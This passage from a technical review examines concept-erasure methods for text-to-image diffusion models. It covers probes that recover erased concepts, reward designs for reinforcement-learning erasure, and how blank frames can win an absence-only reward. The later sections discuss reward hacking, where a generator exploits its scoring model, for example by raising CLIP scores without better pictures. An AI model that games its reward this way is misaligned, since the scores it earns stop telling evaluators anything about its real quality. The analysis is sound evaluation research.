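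The tests covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts. In 67 combinations of method and concept, the edit had suppressed the target well enough to test. A target counted as recovered if a detector found it at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher than with random features and a statistical test confirmed the difference. This happened in 40 of the 67 combinations. Objects and nudity were recovered in 26 of 28 combinations, and styles and copyrighted characters or logos in 14 of 39.

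These figures are probably too high. The 40 combinations include every one that passed under either of two rules for choosing where to intervene; the rules separately gave 22 and 37. Results on the test scenes had also influenced some of the settings. Shi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory for these reasons. For cats erased with UCE, the detector had found a cat in 76% of the images, but in a new test with everything fixed in advance, it found one in 7 of 48 (15%), and in none with random features. In a pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator, the erased dog breed appeared in 11 of 48 images with the chosen features and in 8 with random ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

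Detectors also counted some pictures that contained only cat fur. When three people judged a sample of the cat images, 10 of 20 showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

This probe also supplies information about the target, because the added activity comes from the original model and can produce the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it. It supplies much less than a photograph or a half-finished picture does, because one fixed change doesn't specify a particular cat's pose or position, so the edited network has to generate those itself. Changes taken from a different concept produced the target only 4% of the time on average, compared with 40% for changes taken from the target itself. Much of the ability to draw cats therefore probably survives UCE, which alters only how word vectors enter the denoiser. Shi and colleagues don't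 draw this conclusion and leave open how much information about a target remains.

In their comparison, the added-noise probe brought back the target only 4% of the time when it had a single attempt per image instead of the best of 24.

Audits such as TRACER identify which concept was erased, but they don't show whether the model still knows it, because they detect traces of the edit. A word could stand out in such an audit either because it now behaves like another word or because the edit destroyed its concept.

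### Recovery after further training

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that concepts erased with UCE and ESD often returned with good visual quality after a little fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues describe two forms of this fine-tuning test: training that reverses the edit's guidance, and personalisation, which teaches a model a subject from a few pictures.

For a company that publishes its model's weights, this is a serious weakness whatever its cause, because anyone can train the model further. It is less clear evidence that the concept was still in the model, because personalisation exists to teach models things they have never drawn, such as a customer's own dog. A generator that had completely lost churches could learn them again from pictures of churches.

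How quickly a model relearns an erased concept is better evidence that the concept was still there than the fact that it relearns it at all. If the model relearns churches with a tenth of the training it needs to learn an equally complicated new building, the edit probably left most of the relevant features in place. Training on pictures without any churches would be an even cleaner test, because if the model then produced churches again, it couldn't have learned them from the new pictures.

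### Why a failed probe proves little

Each probe tests one way of producing the target, and a model can block that way while leaving others open. RECE resisted adversarial prompts but not Textual Inversion, and Task Vector did better against both than it did when tested on filling in a Van Gogh painting. Shi and colleagues found that restoring selected features did not recover Monet's style with any of the six methods, but adding the whole average difference in activity between paired prompts brought back his brushwork. The first test alone would have suggested that the style had been removed.

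Removal becomes more plausible as more probes fail to recover the concept, but this can't prove it, because nobody can try every input, intervention and kind of further training. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret if the model has lost much of its general ability. The result is more convincing if the same probe still recovers, from the same model, concepts that should have survived.

Successful probes need a different control, a model that never learned the target. This requires training a model from scratch, which is more practical for small models than for large generators. Researchers could train a CIFAR-10 model without airplane images, then apply every probe to it and to a model from which airplanes were erased. Any airplanes the probes recover from the first model must come from the probes themselves or from the model's general ability to draw. If the probes recover more from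 the edited model, that would be evidence that the edit left some of the concept behind.

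## Training objectives that penalise empty or unrelated images

Developers can penalise black frames during training as well as in tests. Reinforcement learning suits this because it needs only a score for each finished picture, whereas ESD and the anchor methods specify what the denoiser should predict at every step. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a picture, a scoring model rates it, and training makes highly rated pictures more likely. If the score measures only the absence of the target, a black frame can get the maximum score.

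### How a score changes the weights

*FlowErase-RL*, from May 2026, uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model draws a group of pictures for the same prompt, and each picture receives a reward r. The program then calculates the picture's advantage, A, by comparing it with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

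Training moves the weights in this direction:

A · Σ ∇ log p(next image | current image, prompt)

The sum runs over the denoising steps that produced the picture, and ∇ log p is the change in the weights that makes a step more likely. The update therefore makes steps more likely if they led to an above-average picture and less likely if they led to a below-average one. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can change these probabilities, and a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence discourages drift from the original model.

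### Why absence alone is a poor reward

The simplest reward for erasure is

r = 1 − p(target)

where p(target) is the detector's probability that the picture contains the target. Like unlearning accuracy, this reward depends only on whether the detector finds the target.

A black frame can score higher than the correct edit. Suppose the score is one minus the probability of nudity that a detector assigns to the image. If the detector assigns 0.05 to a clothed person on a beach and 0.001 to a black frame, the clothed person scores 0.95 and the black frame 0.999. The detector could instead assign the black frame a high probability, because its training data may have contained nothing similar, but developers shouldn't rely on that.

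### Rewarding a match with the rest of the prompt

To erase nudity, *FlowErase-RL* adds a term for what should remain:

r = α · neutral + β · sensitive + γ · CLIP(image, prompt without nudity)

The objective is a weighted sum of three scores. A nudity detector gives the first two, "neutral" (α = 1) and "sensitive" (β = −2), and CLIP gives the third (γ = 1). GPT-4 wrote the prompts in pairs, one with nudity and one without. The model generates an image from the prompt with nudity, and CLIP measures how well that image matches the clean prompt. A black image does well on the first two scores but badly on the third, because it doesn't match a prompt such as "a person playing on a beach".

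For objects and styles, the erasure reward is the CLIP term alone, so no detector penalises the target directly. A picture of a church by a beach may match "a beach" fairly well, and training rewards leaving out the church only if doing so improves the match.

Other training batches use prompts unrelated to the target and a separate quality reward:

r = CLIP(image, prompt) − 0.5 · [1 − similarity(image, reference image)]

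The reference is a stored picture for the same prompt, and similarity is measured in CLIP's embedding space. The program uses these batches more often when the average erasure reward is high and less often when it is low.

*FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an August follow-up from largely the same team, says that the quality reward prevents "blank frames or severely distorted textures". It describes this reward as the similarity between a picture and its own prompt, added to the erasure reward. In the original method, however, the quality reward applies only to unrelated prompts, so it can discourage blanks only there. On prompts that name the target, only the match with the target-free prompt penalises a blank. Using the quality reward on these prompts would also encourage the model to draw the church. *FlowErase-RL* reports that adding similarity to the full prompt severely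 weakened erasure and barely improved preservation.

The published ablation compares two models trained to forget gas pumps, one with the quality batches and one without, but doesn't measure how often either produces blank images. ResNet-50 recognised gas pumps at 88.8% of the original rate without the batches and at 0% with them. Recognition of other objects hardly differed (97.9% without the batches and 97.8% with them), while FID on ordinary captions fell from 55.50 to 51.02 when the batches were included. Surprisingly, a reward for unrelated prompts made a large difference to erasure, and a test on one object can't explain why.

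On FLUX.1 Schnell, the method reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 602 to 53, while ESD reduced it to 419. When the method erased ten objects one at a time, ResNet-50 recognised the targets at 0.77% of the original rate on average, and other objects at 98.1%. However, a reward for preservation doesn't rule out widespread damage. Preservation was much worse on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where detected body parts fell from 743 to 29, but FID rose from 34.86 to 56.38 and the CLIP score fell from 33.11 to 28.35. Erasing ten objects together from FLUX also raised FID, from 43.55 to 75.07.

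FlowErase-OPD addresses the damage from erasing many concepts together. Sun and colleagues first train a separate model to forget each concept, then train a single student model to imitate them all. The student learns from its own half-finished images, as in the method of Zheng and colleagues, and the original model is its teacher for ordinary captions. The student's training has no reward to exploit, though the student could still copy a teacher that produces blank images. With twelve concepts erased, FID was 42.05, and ResNet-50 recognised the ten erased objects at 0.62% of the original rate.

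Adding the original model as a teacher, to protect the model's output for ordinary captions, raised the remaining nudity from 11.29% to 32.56% of its original level, probably because many of these captions describe people. Adjusting the balance between the teachers during training reduced it to 10.96%.

### Safety plus alignment in ForceForget

Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, also add a safety reward to an alignment reward:

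r = λ₁ · safety + λ₂ · alignment

The safety reward combines the two scores of a nudity detector, again with weights of 1 and −2. The alignment reward is

CLIP(image, filtered caption) + CLIP(image, "a photo of person wearing cloth")

A captioning model describes the picture, and a filter deletes words such as "nude", so "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". CLIP then measures how well the picture matches the filtered caption. Han and Li rescale both rewards to between 0 and 1 so that neither dominates.

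The caption term may not penalise a blank image, because a black frame could closely match a caption such as "a black background". The fixed phrase about a clothed person does penalise it. That may be enough for Han and Li's training prompts, which are single words such as "naked" and "erotic" and describe no scene, but it wouldn't preserve the setting in a longer prompt, such as a beach.

Han and Li also trained with each reward alone. After 50 epochs with only the safety reward, 96.1% of images from sexual prompts passed NudeNet, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 29.84. With only the alignment reward, the figures were 93.9% and 31.01. The safety-only model's CLIP score was 21.16 at epoch 40, about as low as the scores of collapsed models in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, but it recovered within ten epochs. The low score could be a brief collapse or a misprint.

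Their comparison of weights is also hard to interpret. With equal weights, 97.96% of images passed. Doubling the weight on alignment reduced this to 91.41%, but doubling the weight on safety reduced it more, to 81.95%. Variation between training runs may account for much of these differences.

The full method reduced detected body parts from 810 to 38 and raised FID from 19.59 to 26.73. Some harmless pictures lost quality, and Han and Li note that reinforcement learning can make pictures look like cartoons. They used only the alignment reward to erase objects. English springers turned into other dogs, and churches into something like a prayer rug. A prayer rug is a poor substitute for a church in a street scene, though Han and Li call these replacements relevant.

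### A worked example of the summed reward

Suppose the prompt asks for a naked person on a beach, and the model can produce three pictures. These scores are invented, and both rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Picture | Safety | Alignment with "a person on a beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Clothed person on a beach | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Faithful nude on a beach | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The totals depend on the weights:

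| Weight on safety | Weight on alignment | Black frame | Clothed person | Faithful nude | Clothed person's lead over black frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.30 | 3.35 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With equal weights, the clothed person scores highest by a wide margin. If the weight on alignment falls below about 0.07, the black frame scores highest. If the weight on alignment is very high, the nude scores higher than the black frame, so training would favour nudes if the model hasn't yet drawn any clothed people for this prompt.

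If half of a GRPO group shows clothed people and half is black, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the clothed images lead by 0.65 or 0.02, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes how this turns tiny differences in score into large advantages. With a lead of 0.02, an error of 0.03 in the detector's score could put the black frames ahead, and training would then push towards them just as strongly.

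The scale of each reward matters as much as its weight. Raw CLIP similarities cover a narrow range, perhaps 0.15 for the black frame and 0.28 for the clothed person. With the weights from *FlowErase-RL*, if the detector gives the clothed person 0.95 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "sensitive", that image receives a reward of 0.95 − 0.10 + 0.28 = 1.13, while the black frame, with a perfect safety score, receives 1.15. Rescaling the rewards, as Han and Li do, reduces this risk.

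Multiplying the rewards would be another safeguard. With the scores in the first table, the black frame would get 0.10, the clothed person 0.76 and the nude 0.03, so a perfect safety score couldn't make up for a missing scene.

### A pure absence reward without visible collapse

In *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to unlearn each of 20 kinds of object, using only prompts that named the target. The reward was proportional to 1 − p(target), which a blank image should maximise, and they included no reward for preserving other content.

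The method also trains a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished picture. The advantage at each step is the actual reward minus this prediction. Subtracting the prediction makes individual updates less erratic without changing their average direction.

On the *UNLEARNCANVAS* benchmark, the method's unlearning accuracy was 95.37%, the highest of the eleven methods compared. Its accuracy on objects it was not meant to erase was 81.64%, compared with 96.35% for SalUn, 55.78% for ESD and 39.35% for Unified Concept Editing. This second accuracy ranged from 64.76% after erasing fish to 96.42% after erasing rabbits. A separate model trained to avoid nudity produced 40 detected body parts, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

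Vysotskyi and colleagues report that the pictures usually changed in plausible ways instead of collapsing into noise. Another object or a person replaced the target, or the target blended into its surroundings. The paper shows examples from different stages of training and, for each erased class, a matrix of the labels that the benchmark's classifier assigned to the new pictures.

These matrices can suggest what replaced the target, but they can't rule out blanks, because the classifier has no label for an empty picture. The example pictures are better evidence, though they are only a selection. The benchmark's prompts also name a style, as in "a Cats image in Watercolor style". Checking whether the new picture is still a watercolour would be a simple test of how much of the prompt the model still follows.

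Vysotskyi and colleagues attribute the preservation of other concepts to the original model and to the limited changes in its weights, but they don't test this explanation. The following reasons for the absence of blanks are also inferences:

- **The starting point.** The model can learn only from pictures it actually draws. A pretrained model asked for a cat in a studio will sometimes draw a studio with no clear cat, but almost never a black frame. Once ordinary pictures without cats earn nearly the maximum, a blank offers little extra reward.
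- **Small adapters.** The training adds small matrices to the network and leaves the original weights frozen. This restricts the possible changes, but such adapters might still be able to make a model produce blanks.
- **Clipped updates.** The clipping range is only 0.01% on either side of the old probability. This keeps each update small, though many small updates can still add up to a large change.
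- **Short training.** The published settings imply 16 pictures per epoch, or 1,600 to 4,000 over a whole run. Longer training might have found worse solutions.

A formula shows why staying close to the original model could be enough. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, an objective that *GARDO* (2025) discusses as a defence against exploiting the reward. The best possible distribution of pictures is then

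p*(image | prompt) ∝ p₀(image | prompt) · exp(r/β)

where p₀ is the original model's distribution. Two pictures with the same reward keep their original relative odds. If an empty table was ten million times as likely as a black frame, it stays ten million times as likely.

This holds even when erasure is strong. With a reward of 0 for pictures with an apple and 1 for those without, β has to be about 0.11 to reduce the share of apple pictures from the original 99% to 1%. At that value, an extra reward of 0.05 for the black frame would make it only about 1.6 times as likely relative to the table, so its probability would still be negligible.

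*TILDE* uses a similar idea as a training target. It looks for the smallest change to the original model that keeps the target concept within a limit, and it preserves the relative proportions of harmless pictures for each prompt.

Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning relies on clipping rather than such a penalty, so the formula doesn't directly explain its results. Repeating the experiment with longer training, looser clipping or all the weights free to change would show which restrictions matter.

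### When the scoring model also grades the result

Any fixed scoring model has weaknesses, and an image generator trained against it for long enough may learn to exploit them. It could draw nudity that the detector misses, or pictures that CLIP scores highly but that look wrong to people. Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge the risk of fooling the detector. When the training score improves but the quality it was meant to measure gets worse, researchers call it reward hacking.

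In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro with different rewards and tracked other measures during training. A reward based on human preferences improved colour and appeal, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. A reward from an object detector had roughly the opposite effect. Combining the two helped only partly, and distorted or duplicated objects appeared with every reward.

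Hong and colleagues tested the scoring models on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible flaws. The human-preference model scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and the object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143. Adding such scores to an erasure reward might prevent blank frames but still allow flawed images, such as a clothed person with three arms.

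The erasure studies differ in how far they separate training from grading:

| Method and target | Scoring models in training | Main measures of erasure | Main measures of preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning, objects | CLIP-based classifier | The benchmark's classifier | The benchmark's classifier, FID |
| Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning, nudity | Nudity detector | NudeNet | CLIP score |
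| ForceForget, nudity | Nudity detector, CLIP | NudeNet | CLIP score, FID, celebrity detector, question-answering model |
| FlowErase-RL, nudity | Nudity detector, CLIP | NudeNet | CLIP score, FID |
| FlowErase-RL, objects | CLIP | ResNet-50 | CLIP score, FID, ResNet-50 on other objects |

All of these methods use a separate detector to measure erasure. For preservation, however, ForceForget and FlowErase-RL use CLIP both as a reward and as a reported measure. FlowErase-RL also takes some of its training prompts from COCO, the source of its test captions.

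After erasing nudity, *FlowErase-RL* reports a CLIP score of 32.57, up from the original model's 31.33, and interprets this as better generation. A slight improvement in FID gives this some support. But after objects were erased, the average CLIP score rose from 31.22 to 31.58 while FID worsened from 43.55 to 46.09. This would be expected if the model had learned to raise its CLIP score without drawing better pictures, though it could have other causes. ResNet-50, which was not used in training, still recognised the other objects, so the model had clearly kept much of its real ability.

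Some methods avoid a learned reward. In *EraseFlow*, Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) argue that reliable scoring models don't exist for arbitrary concepts. One version of their method that used a reward became unstable and eventually collapsed. Their final version gives the same reward to every picture drawn from an anchor prompt, such as "fully-dressed person", and trains the model to produce those pictures when prompted for nudity. This is another form of substitution, and it doesn't favour blank images.

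Evaluators should grade an edited model with detectors and preservation tests that were not used in its training, and have people look at some of the images. A different detector helps only if it has different weaknesses, since two nudity detectors trained on similar photographs may both miss the same painted nude.

Comparisons between methods also need to account for how far each one optimised its reward. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at the same training reward, then measures fidelity, diversity and other qualities separately. For erasure, researchers could stop each method when the training detector finds the target in, say, 5% of pictures, then compare how much of each scene remains.
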